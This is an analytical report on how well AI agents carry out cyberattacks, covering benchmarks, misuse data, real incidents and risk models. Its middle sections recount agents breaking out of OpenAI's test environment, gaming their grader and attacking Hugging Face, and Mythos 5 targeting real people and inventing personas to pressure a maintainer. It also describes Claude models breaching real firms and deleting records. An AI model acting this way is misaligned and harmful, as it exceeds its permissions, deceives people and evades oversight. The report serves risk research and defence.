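Irregular, which runs FrontierCyber, also has a test called CyScenarioBench, with ten long scenarios in which an agent has to plan an attack, adapt and recover when something fails. In results Epoch AI collected up to June 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored 0%, Opus 4.8 16.6%, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Mythos 5 36.7%. Irregular later reported 27% for Sol and 59% for GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded at least once on nine of the ten scenarios.

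Astra's odds of success were thus about 3.9 times Sol's, similar to the ratios on FrontierCyber (3.5) and on OpenAI's set of 20 recent browser flaws (4.9). So Astra improved about as much at long operations as at exploiting unfamiliar software. But these may not be separate improvements, because a model that writes better exploits will also get further in a long scenario.

Comparing long scenarios with short tasks gives better evidence that orchestration is a distinct skill. Irregular's 22 short tasks cover network attacks, finding and exploiting flaws, and evading detection. Astra succeeded every time at the network attack tasks and the flaw tasks, but failed about 41% of its attempts at long scenarios. Mythos Preview showed a similar pattern in the UK institute's tests. It solved the six longest tasks in the shorter suite every time, although each would take an expert at least eight hours.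 But even its later version failed The Last Ones in four out of ten attempts.

In both cases, a model that scored almost perfectly on the separate parts of an attack often failed to complete a whole one. Poor orchestration is the obvious explanation, but the ranges may also contain harder flaws than the short tasks. Astra's weakness at evasion could have contributed to its failures if the scenarios penalise detection.

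### OpenAI's ranges and Booz Allen's index

OpenAI tests models on 15 internal cyber ranges. According to Epoch AI, the agent has to plan how to reach an abstract goal, exploit weaknesses common in real networks, and link the exploits together. OpenAI counts a range as solved if the model succeeds in at least one of 16 attempts.

This rule gives high scores to unreliable models. An agent that succeeds in 10% of attempts has an 81% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. The rule may be reasonable for an attacker with thousands of possible victims, who can move on after a failure. It overstates the agent's chances against one well-guarded company, where the first failure may alert the defenders.

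The Cyber Weapon Index comes from Booz Allen, a US government contractor that sells cybersecurity services, so it benefits when customers take the threat seriously. The index has two parts (Sanabria, 2026, *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*). The first tests whether a model can find flaws in compiled programs without seeing the source code. The second tests how far a model gets in an intrusion into a Windows network, where the final goal is administrator control over the whole network.

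Only Claude Mythos got full marks on the intrusion in the first edition, and GPT-6 Astra matched it less than a week later. Full marks seem to require reliable success, and three other models reached the goal only sometimes. One of them, GLM-5.2, is open-weight, so anyone can already download a model that occasionally completes this attack. Booz Allen expects all the models to master both parts within six months.

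Sanabria points out that Booz Allen gave no costs, and that even a five-figure bill might deter criminals. Zero Energy has since weakened this objection, at least for computing costs. It reports a median computing cost of $168 on a network that the institute had worked hard to secure.

Booz Allen tested the models without supporting software to measure what they could do alone. But attackers can add such software, and The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that it took little to change the models' ranking. Tests of models without it may therefore be a poor guide to which ones are dangerous in practice.

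### The missing defenders

The institute's first two ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the agents started with access to the network. The institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

This head start matters less for misuse, since criminals can buy access, than for a model that acts without authority.

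The lack of defenders is a bigger problem. Suppose each action has a 1% chance of triggering an alarm that ends the attack. An agent that completes 32 steps with one action each would finish undetected 72% of the time, while an agent that needs five actions per step would do so 20% of the time. On a range where alarms have no effect, both agents would get the same score.

| Test | Where the agent starts | Defences | Results |
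|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Inside the network | No active defenders | Later Mythos Preview, 6 of 10; GPT-5.5, 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Inside the network | No active defenders | Later Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Effectively inside, by mistake | Automated controls, no security team | GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra, 11 of 11 |
| Cyber Weapon Index, intrusion part | At the point of first access | Accounts differ | Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra, full marks |

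Sanabria assumes that the models faced no active defenses in Booz Allen's test, while The Next Web calls the network "defended". Both could be partly right, because Booz Allen used intrusion-detection sensors for scoring, and these may have only recorded attacks without stopping them.

Agents had no reason to avoid detection in the early ranges, so those ranges provide no evidence about stealth. Irregular's short tasks provide a little evidence. Astra scored 52% on evasion and Sol 51%, although Astra was much better at almost everything else. Astra solved 20 of the 22 short tasks at least once and had perfect scores in the other two categories, so both unsolved tasks must have been about evasion. With so few tasks, two very hard ones could hold down the average even if Astra had become stealthier in general.

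*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) included decoy machines and protective software in some of its simulated networks. In selected networks, another AI agent acted as the defender and responded to suspicious activity such as repeated failed logins. The attacking agents could often recover when antivirus software removed their files, but they repeatedly attacked the decoys and left warnings in the logs. The best attacking agent used GPT-5.5, so these results predate Astra and may well understate what agents can do now.

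Testers also have to decide what counts as a successful defense. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) set AI attackers against AI defenders in a competition and found that the defenders' effectiveness depended heavily on the criteria for success. If the only criterion is stopping the attack, for example, a defender could succeed by shutting down every server, which few companies would accept.

Many real victims resemble an undefended range because they are slow to notice intruders. Mandiant's espionage cases typically went unnoticed for months, while GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took less than a day. The results are therefore decent evidence of danger to organisations that don't watch their networks closely. They are much weaker evidence about banks or intelligence agencies, whose staff may notice an intrusion within minutes. Thesis9 adds that Zero Energy is smaller than most corporate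 networks and has no cloud systems or real users, which gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search.

### What would a test of orchestration alone look like?

To isolate orchestration, a tester would give every agent the same starting access, token budget and list of flaws, with a working exploit for each flaw, and keep the defenders' behaviour the same. The agent would still have to choose which machines to attack and in what order, decide how much risk of detection to accept, and recover when a step failed.

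The tester could then run the same range without supplying the flaws and exploits. If supplying them raised an agent's success rate from 20% to 80%, its main limitation was its ability to find flaws or write exploits. If the rate rose only to 25%, orchestration was the more likely problem.

Of the tests described here, AgentCyberRange comes closest to this design. It scores attacks on web applications separately from attacks that spread through a company's internal network, and it can give agents different amounts of help. Its eight internal networks contain 156 machines, of which only 43 lie on a route the attacker needs. With no hints, GPT-5.5 completed 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the internal network tasks. With the most detailed hints, those rates rose to 33.0% and 46.3%.

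The hints doubled the web score but raised the internal score by less than half. For the internal networks, the hints named specific flaws and other weaknesses, so discovery should no longer have been much of an obstacle, but GPT-5.5 still failed more than half of the tasks. Poor orchestration caused failures in the runs without hints, where Liu and colleagues found that agents wasted effort on machines with no usable weakness and didn't search captured machines thoroughly for information that would take them further.

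But the test doesn't hold exploit skill fixed, because the agents got the names of flaws but not working exploits. In one network, GPT-5.5 failed to break into a machine using a ready-made exploit, then succeeded in another attempt after writing its own. Some hints also gave the location of leaked passwords, which left the agent with less orchestration to do. Each attempt was limited to two hours, while GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours for Zero Energy, so GPT-5.5 may have failed some attempts because it ran out of time.

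Giving the agent working exploits would solve the first of these problems, but a range would still test orchestration against only one target. Criminals also decide which of thousands of organisations to attack and when to give up on one and try another. An agent that can take over a network in 15 hours for $168 could attack many at once, and the total damage might depend more on how well it chose targets than on whether it succeeded in six or nine attempts out of ten.

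## What did AI contribute in real attacks?

Most of the people Anthropic caught misusing its models for hacking wanted help writing malicious software, and few used AI inside a victim's network. But in the best-documented break-ins, AI agents carried out most of the steps. Anthropic concludes that orchestration separates the most dangerous attackers from the rest. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it appears, because the agents in those break-ins also exploited software flaws, and Anthropic's statistics don't measure damage.

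### What 832 banned accounts used AI for

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample includes only banned accounts with enough detail to show what the user was doing. The researchers summarised each account's activity, identified the attack methods and matched them to the ATT&CK catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations across all 14 tactics then in the catalogue.

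The most common reported use was malware development, by 560 accounts (67%). Almost as many used AI to make malicious files harder for security software to recognise. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, or getting from one machine to another inside a victim's network. This made up about 100 of the observations (0.7%).

Two thirds of these people wanted malware written, which is a different skill from finding flaws, writing exploits or running attacks, so testing and release rules based on any of those three skills could miss it.

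The mix changed a little during the year. In the second six months, the researchers saw 12% less development of malware and other tools than in the first, and 8.9% more searching for user accounts on systems the attacker had already entered. They take this as a sign that attackers are starting to use AI for live operations.

The study ended just before Anthropic gave its partners Mythos Preview, which is far better at writing exploits than the company's earlier models. The people in the study had weaker models that could not have helped them much with difficult exploits. The small role of exploits in their activity is therefore poor evidence of what attackers would do with a model like Mythos Preview.

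### How Anthropic scores an attacker

The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three parts.

| Part | Maximum | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 35 | Clear intent, technical skill, threat-intelligence signals, efforts to avoid detection |
| The model's contribution | 35 | A model that can enable the harm, used through a coding agent or a programming interface |
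| Impact | 30 | Actual or potential consequences |

Guru and colleagues add the parts of their risk score because they want to notice dangerous users before anyone gets hurt. Many other risk formulas multiply their parts, so a zero in one makes the total zero. Under the additive score, an account with 30 points for threat, 30 for the model's contribution and none for impact would score 60, although it had no victim. This makes the score useful for deciding whom to investigate but a poor measure of harm. The researchers also warn that it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

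The 54 accounts that used AI for lateral movement scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. No other technique was as strong a marker of a high score. The number of different techniques an account used was a much weaker marker. Its correlation with the score was 0.27, so it explains only about 7% of the variation. Technical skill was also weakly correlated with the rest of the score, at 0.28.

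The researchers conclude from these results and one espionage campaign that orchestration has replaced technical skill as the difference between low-risk and high-risk attackers.

### Does the score show that orchestration is the dangerous skill?

The gap between scores of 56.4 and 46.8 may partly result from how the study calculates risk. Its scoring gives lateral movement one of the highest weights. If an account gets extra points for lateral movement, it will score higher whether or not it does more damage, and ten extra points would be enough to explain the gap. The researchers checked for a similar problem with technical skill by removing it from the score, and the ranking of accounts hardly changed. Removing the points for lateral movement would better test their conclusion about orchestration.

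The extra points for coding agents and programming interfaces are probably a smaller source of bias. About 80% of the accounts had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so most of them got these points. People who used only the ordinary chat window scored about the same as people who used only the agent.

A bigger problem is that lateral movement is a stage of an attack, while orchestration is a skill. An attacker who made every decision and asked the model for one command to reach the next machine would count among the 54, but an agent that chose its own targets and failed to get into any of them would not. ATT&CK has no entry for an agent deciding on its own what to do next, as the researchers point out, so their counts can't show how often this happened.

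Averages are also a poor measure of total harm. Even if the score measured harm, the 54 accounts would be responsible for just under 8% of it, because there are so few of them. Their true share could be much higher or lower. The score is capped at 100, about twice the average account's score, but a campaign against several governments could easily do a thousand times as much damage as the average account.

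The share of accounts rated medium-risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. The rise could also reflect better models, since the score partly depends on how much the model can help.

### Attacks that people directed

The strongest example supporting Anthropic's conclusion is GTG-1002, the company's name for the group behind an espionage campaign it reported in November 2025. The group got the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts did.

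The group connected Claude Code to existing open-source security-testing tools. According to Guru and colleagues, the agent then mapped the victims' systems, exploited a flaw in a web server, collected login keys and used them to move through a victim's cloud systems. It adapted to unfamiliar equipment without waiting for instructions. People set the overall direction and controlled the final step, which was downloading the data. The group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

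Anthropic awards points for clear intent and actual consequences, and GTG-1002 clearly showed both, so the maximum score adds nothing to this evidence. The group's use of ordinary open-source tools is better evidence, because it suggests that the group's advantage didn't come from unusual software and that having an agent do the routine work of many specialists made a real difference. But the agent also had to exploit a flaw, so the campaign doesn't show how much orchestration contributed on its own. It is also unknown how many of the same targets the group would have reached without AI.

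In the other known cases, AI did quite different work.

| Case | What AI did | Way in | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, reported November 2025 | Ran most of the attack under human direction | A flaw in a web server, then stolen keys | Break-ins at government and infrastructure targets, with data stolen |
| Attacks on BeyondTrust's software, early 2026 | Found the flaw, for defenders | The flaw, after publication | Six groups attacked, stealing data and installing malicious programs |
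| Zero-day exploit that Google caught, May 2026 | Probably helped to develop the exploit | A flaw with no fix | None known, and Google may have prevented mass use |

The exploit that Google caught seems to be the most advanced use of AI for exploit development in the table. It did no known harm, but it could have been the most damaging of the three cases if Google had found it a few weeks later.

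Attackers can benefit from AI without finding a new flaw. The AI framework that Google and Mandiant described in November 2026 exploited flaws that already had patches. Installing those patches would have protected an organisation from that part of the attack.

Some attackers don't need a flaw. In Anthropic's study, the highest-risk accounts were three to five times as likely as the whole group to use AI in connection with valid accounts (real logins an attacker has obtained). Trying large numbers of leaked passwords was about equally common among the highest-risk and lowest-risk accounts. This fits the idea that getting a password is easy and knowing what to do with it is harder. A criminal with a working login would gain most from an agent that is good at the rest of the attack. However, the comparison uses the same risk score, so it has the same circularity problem.

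### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, the test of exploit development, on several models with reduced safeguards. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with each other. But about 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

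An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, did most of the work. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents soon worked out how to get the correct answers by cheating. But they believed the scoring program would also check their methods, so they kept looking for ways to fool it.

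OpenAI says a main cause of the attack was that agents were looking online for solutions to their tasks. METR thinks they mostly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked, since many already had their answers. METR's explanation fits the messages better. Either way, the attack could not have improved any agent's score, because OpenAI's version of the scoring program never checked how an agent got its answer.

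All three offensive skills contributed. The agents found and exploited previously unknown flaws in software on OpenAI's network, which gave them access to the internet. There they found 14 Hugging Face logins that users had accidentally made public. These logins made it possible for them to find and exploit more unknown flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents had administrator-level access to several groups of servers less than 13 hours after they first ran commands on one server.

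The agents also organised themselves. While it was active, one agent sent about a tenth of all the work assignments on the message board. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. METR believes that together they reached milestones a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with a lot of time. But they also quarrelled, duplicated work and broke things other agents were using, and METR could not tell how much of the coordination helped.

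The agents relied on new flaws as well as orchestration. Without those flaws, they would probably have stayed inside the test environment, and the public logins alone would not have given them control of Hugging Face's servers. They also planned poorly in one important respect, spending days on an attack that could not achieve its purpose. A human attacker using the same agents would have started with internet access and a better goal, and so would not have needed a way out of OpenAI's network, but would still have needed a way into Hugging Face.

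N-days are still useful to agents that can find zero-days, as they are to people who can. About a week later, some of the agents took a published exploit for a known flaw, adapted it, gained full control of a machine at OpenAI and moved further into the company's research network.

#### What the break-in cost

OpenAI says the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained production credentials and a limited amount of internal data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which the company published before it knew who was responsible, reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets, and was still checking whether the attack had affected customer or partner data.

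The agents had enough access to do much more damage than they did. Most of them were looking for information about a test, whereas a criminal with the same access might have deleted data or demanded a ransom. The modest harm therefore reflects the agents' goals more than their abilities.

METR did not examine the extent of the damage, so its report is not an independent check on these accounts. Its counts are also approximate, because the investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, could not run the main model, and relied on other AI agents, which often make mistakes, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

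AI also helped the victim, Hugging Face, to notice the attack. Hugging Face then used AI agents to reconstruct it from more than 17,000 recorded events. The commercial models it tried first refused to analyse the attackers' commands, because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from a criminal, so it used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead.

#### Skill and willingness

When the attack on Hugging Face began, 533 agents were using the message board, and more than 90% of them soon joined in. METR found that agents realised the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group. A few refused, and some destroyed data to stop others from sharing it.

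OpenAI paused some of its training after the incident and later tested how the set-up affected this behaviour. When the models ran with the instructions and supporting software that customers get, their tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100. The models were no less skilled, so we could not have predicted the drop from their scores for discovery, exploit development and orchestration alone.

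### Mythos 5 and the UK institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a different kind of incident later that month, while running a challenge on its cyber ranges with seven models. It had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off their cyber safeguards. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

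Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The tenth was one of 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. That is 21% of the Mythos 5 runs and 3% of the Sol runs, but the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used, so its decision may have added several runs to the count.

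In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no real-world harm, but says that several cases came close to succeeding.

The main skill in that case was deception, which discovery and exploit benchmarks don't test. An orchestration test could include it, since choosing to target a person is a decision about how to run an attack. But a simulated network usually contains no people to deceive, so a model could take over the whole network without the test measuring how well it deceives people.

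An error in the task instructions explains some of the behaviour. In several runs, it led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without breaking the rules. But Mythos 5 also attacked outsiders in some runs where it had everything it needed to succeed.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less prominent results in models from other companies. A model's stated belief that nobody will get hurt is therefore a poor safeguard.

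### Other tests that reached real systems

Anthropic had four incidents of its own, in which Claude models attacked real systems during an outside partner's tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, and used a login from one of them to enter a security company's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the test's fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model and an early version of Opus 4.6 also broke into other organisations' systems.

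Anthropic says one agent acted alone in each run, for 10 to 34 hours. Real harm therefore does not require a large group of agents, although the Hugging Face attack reached much further.

Anthropic then tested its models on a simulated version of one of these situations. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1 is at least as skilled at cyber tasks as Mythos 5, so a gate based on skill alone would miss this difference, as it would with Astra and Sol. Before doing anything harmful, the newer models always stated, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so they could be more or less likely to cause harm on a real network.

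In another incident, a testing error at Meta gave a model internet access, and the model exploited a flaw at another company. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that these incidents had different causes but one common failure: "You just don't test without monitoring." In support of this, OpenAI found that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

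### Why the known cases are a poor sample

AI companies can see how people use the models they host, but usually not what happens on a criminal's own computer. Hugging Face had a detailed log of the attack and still could not tell which model was behind it. Most cases with good information about AI's role therefore come from the company whose model was involved, and they probably leave out criminals who run open-weight models on their own machines.

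Some uses of AI are also easier to detect than others. An agent inside a company's network leaves traces, while someone searching open-source code for flaws looks much like an honest researcher. The record of real attacks is therefore plausibly biased toward cases where AI ran the attack. As an invented example, suppose 100 attackers use AI only to find flaws in software on their own computers, and another 100 let agents run whole attacks. If investigators catch 2% of the first group and 40% of the second, the record will show two cases of AI finding flaws and 40 of AI running attacks, although both uses were equally common.

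A small sample would be a problem even without this bias. If investigators described five serious attacks chosen at random and none used a secret new flaw, up to 45% of all such attacks could still use one (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval).

The accidents during tests are also a poor basis for estimating how often models will attack without permission. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found six runs, or about one in 23,500, in which a model had entered real systems. AISI saw unauthorised actions in about one in five of its runs with Mythos 5. The rates aren't directly comparable because the definitions differ, Anthropic's search also covered other models, and many of those models may never have tried to go online. Neither rate applies to a released model with its safeguards on, or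 to a model used by a criminal who wants it to attack.

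## What do risk models say about which part limits harm?

No single skill limits harm in all published risk models of cyberattacks, partly because the models cover different attacks. Exploit development seems to limit destructive worms, which are programs that spread between machines by themselves. The ability to coordinate attacks on many targets limits the largest attacks on a power grid. In models of more ordinary crime, no factor dominates.

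A risk model splits harm into factors, such as the number of attackers and the chance that an attack works, and estimates how AI would change each one. Researchers can then ask what would happen if only one factor changed, which records of past attacks rarely show. But most of the numbers are experts' guesses, and some come from an AI model imitating experts.

### What a capability score leaves out

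Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argued in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that testing what a language model can do isn't enough to estimate risk. A risk assessment has to identify a hazard and estimate how often it will occur and how much damage it will do. A benchmark identifies a hazard, and attackers are more likely to use a model often if it scores high, since they prefer tools that work. But the score doesn't show whether they will adopt the model or how much harm they would do with it.

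Attackers are more likely to adopt AI if it cuts their costs, lets them target many victims at once, requires little expertise, or helps them get past defences. The damage then depends on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and how many people it enables to carry out attacks who couldn't before.

Researchers have previously misjudged which techniques attackers would adopt. Since 2013 they have written thousands of papers on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a machine-learning system. Lukošiūtė and Swanda knew of no documented case in which an attacker had used the mathematical methods from this research to cause harm in a working product. People who want to fool a camera tend to use simpler methods, such as wearing a mask.

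### Phishing after ChatGPT

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. The FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in phishing in 2023, although ChatGPT had been able to write fluent emails since its release in November 2022. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away web addresses. The numbers then stayed stable. Lukošiūtė and Swanda concluded that writing emails was probably not the bottleneck, since Freenom's closure had affected phishing so much more than ChatGPT's release.

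They also considered that criminals might have been slow to adopt the technology, or that scammers might not want fluent emails. The researcher Cormac Herley has argued that scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply.

Criminals now seem to use AI widely. According to Swif, a software vendor, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA found AI use "to some extent" in more than 80% of the phishing emails it analysed from late 2024 and early 2025. That could include emails in which AI only corrected the spelling. *‘What a fool I was’* (Mendoza, Linderman and Kinetz, 2026) puts reported scam losses at a record $15.9 billion, but it is unclear from this total how much AI contributed.

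Wide adoption of AI by criminals is consistent with the bottleneck argument. If writing never limited how many victims they reached, they could all switch to AI and save some time without reaching any more.

Lukošiūtė's own later work suggests that the flat statistics were weak evidence. In *Global Cybercrime Damages*, Lukošiūtė, Halstead and Righetti (2026) compared 27 estimates of the cost of cybercrime and produced their own, of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. A 20% increase caused by AI would add $100 billion a year, but they think the data are too incomplete to detect such an increase directly.

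A doubling of phishing attacks would probably have shown up in the counts, but a rise of a fifth could easily have gone unnoticed. The counts also didn't measure whether each email fooled more people. So the example doesn't show that AI had no effect on phishing, though it is still a good warning against inferring a crime wave from a benchmark score.

### The basic formula

SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, has published one of the most detailed methods for including the missing factors. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate harm as a product:

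expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 200 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, 7.4% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $50,000. Multiplying these four numbers gives an expected harm of $7.4 million a year. Doubling any one of them doubles the harm, so the formula alone doesn't show which skill matters most. For that, we need to look at what determines the chance of success.

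Suppose an attacker can get in with an exploit, which works with chance *e*, or with a stolen password, which works with chance *c*. The attacker then completes the later steps with chance *o*. Entry fails only if both the exploit and the password fail, so:

success = [1 − (1 − *e*)(1 − *c*)] × *o*

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses the same structure for an attacker who can get in through phishing or a software flaw. The numbers below are invented.

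| Case | Exploit works (*e*) | Password works (*c*) | Later steps work (*o*) | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords available | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 7.4% |
| Same, with exploits twice as good | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 8.8% |
| Same, with later steps twice as good | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 14.8% |
| No working passwords | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 2% |
| Same, with exploits twice as good | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 4% |
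| Same, with later steps twice as good | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 4% |

When attackers can use stolen passwords, doubling the exploit's chance of working raises harm by only 19%, while doubling the success rate of the later steps doubles harm. At a company where stolen passwords don't work, doubling either one doubles harm. The step that limits harm therefore depends on the target, and exploit development matters more to attackers when a company protects its logins well.

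If an AI agent already completes the later steps every time, better orchestration can't raise its chance of success. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect record on the Zero Energy range suggests that agents could soon do this on networks that nobody watches closely.

The formula for entry assumes that the exploit and the password succeed or fail independently, but a company that is slow to install fixes is probably also careless with passwords. Suppose half the targets are careless, with *e* = 0.2, *c* = 0.6 and *o* = 0.4, and the other half are so careful that no attack works. The averages are the same as in the first row of the table, but 13.6% of attacks succeed instead of 7.4%. Doubling *e* raises the success rate by 12% instead of 19%, because the companies with exploitable flaws are also the ones whose passwords work for attackers.

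The four main factors can also affect each other. A higher success rate makes attacks more profitable, which might attract more attackers. If doubling the success rate also doubled the number of attackers, harm would quadruple. Harm could rise much less if the extra losses led companies to spend more on defence.

### SaferAI's nine scenarios

In December 2025 SaferAI applied its method to real kinds of attack, modelling nine scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). The paper rates the attackers on RAND's five-level scale, which runs from amateurs (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5).

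| Attacker | Target | Method | Estimated harm with the AI of late 2025, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Phishing and fraudulent business emails | Higher (largest increase) |
| OC2 | Same | Bought passwords, then data theft and extortion | Higher |
| OC2 | Same | Phishing and password-stealing malware, to sell access | Higher |
| OC3 | Same | Flooding a service with traffic | Higher |
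| OC3 | Small company | Ransomware, entering through a flaw in an exposed application | Higher |
| OC3 | Large company | Same | Lower |
| OC4 | Small infrastructure facility | Sabotage, entering through the office network | Higher |
| OC4 | Large infrastructure facility | Same | Higher |
| OC5 | Targets of interest to governments | Espionage with malware | Lower |

The researchers first estimated the harm from each scenario without AI, using incident data, case studies and a specialist's review. They divided each attack into the ATT&CK tactics it requires and estimated the chance of completing each tactic if the previous one had worked. Multiplying these chances gives the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

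To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers linked the factors to scores on two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 puzzles in the style of hacking competitions, which they ranked in difficulty by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench has 40 real flaws from bug-bounty programmes, which the AI has to detect, exploit or patch. Experts imagined an AI that could solve every task up to a given difficulty and estimated how it would change each factor. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range.

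Finally, the researchers combined the answers by simulation. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies these values to get an annual loss. Repeating this many times gives a range of possible losses that reflects both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement between experts.

#### The results

AI at the level of late 2025 raised the estimated harm in seven of the nine scenarios, and an AI that could solve the hardest tasks on both benchmarks raised it further. None of the four main factors was consistently the largest contributor, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest. The AI-generated explanations for this mentioned the risk of getting caught and the shortage of infrastructure, neither of which an exploit would fix.

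The study's summary lists Execution, Impact and Initial Access as the tactics that AI helped most. Its detailed results add Lateral Movement and Privilege Escalation. The pattern was inconsistent, and the chance of Initial Access fell in some scenarios.

Phishing had the largest increase, but this isn't new evidence against Lukošiūtė and Swanda, because the forecast relies on the assumption they questioned. The estimate came from simulated experts, who gave much the same reasons, such as personalised emails, that people had given for expecting a surge after ChatGPT. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that neither benchmark tests deception.

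The two decreases are also doubtful. According to the simulated experts, the AI of the time would have misled skilled attackers or slowed them down. This may have been true, but part of the fall came from the way the researchers turned ranges into averages. For quantities such as the size of a ransom, they used this formula:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose that without AI, the most likely ransom is $1 million and the range is $0.1 million to $10 million. The average is $2.35 million. If a simulated expert keeps the most likely value but narrows the range to $0.5 million to $2 million, the average falls to about $1.08 million. The estimated harm has more than halved, although the expert gave no reason to expect smaller ransoms. The researchers found that their simulated experts often narrowed ranges this way.

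#### Why the results don't rank the three skills

We can't tell from the study whether discovery, exploit development or orchestration matters most, because it scores ATT&CK tactics, which don't correspond to these skills. Finding flaws and writing exploits fall mostly under the Resource Development tactic. In some scenarios Murray and colleagues gave this tactic a 100% chance of success, reasoning that an attack doesn't start without it. Any benefit from better preparation then appears in other factors, such as the number of attempts or the chance of Initial Access. A better exploit and a better phishing email can both raise the chance of Initial Access, so we can't separate their effects using that score.

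Orchestration has no tactic of its own. Murray and colleagues say that AI could help attackers plan, and suggest that later studies use benchmarks that test this ability more directly.

The study also measures how much AI improves each step, which is different from how much the step limits attackers. A factor's share of the increase depends on the logarithm of its growth. If AI doubles the chance of completing one step and raises the chance of completing another by half, the first accounts for 63% of the increase and the second for 37%. A step that AI doesn't improve accounts for none of it, even if nine in ten attacks fail there. That step would be the bottleneck, and a future model that improved it could lead to far more harm.

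### How much the experts disagreed

Human experts made estimates for only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. The researchers invited 43 specialists, and nine took part. Each had to make 50 sets of estimates, one for each combination of ten factors and five benchmark tasks, then discuss them with the others and revise them.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about chances of success, perhaps partly because a chance can't exceed 100%. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined AI became more capable. Experts should have given wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, but some hardly did. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts.

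For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds, and one human specialist checked the results for implausible values. In the ransomware scenario, where they could compare the two methods, the simulated experts' estimates of the chances of success were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower.

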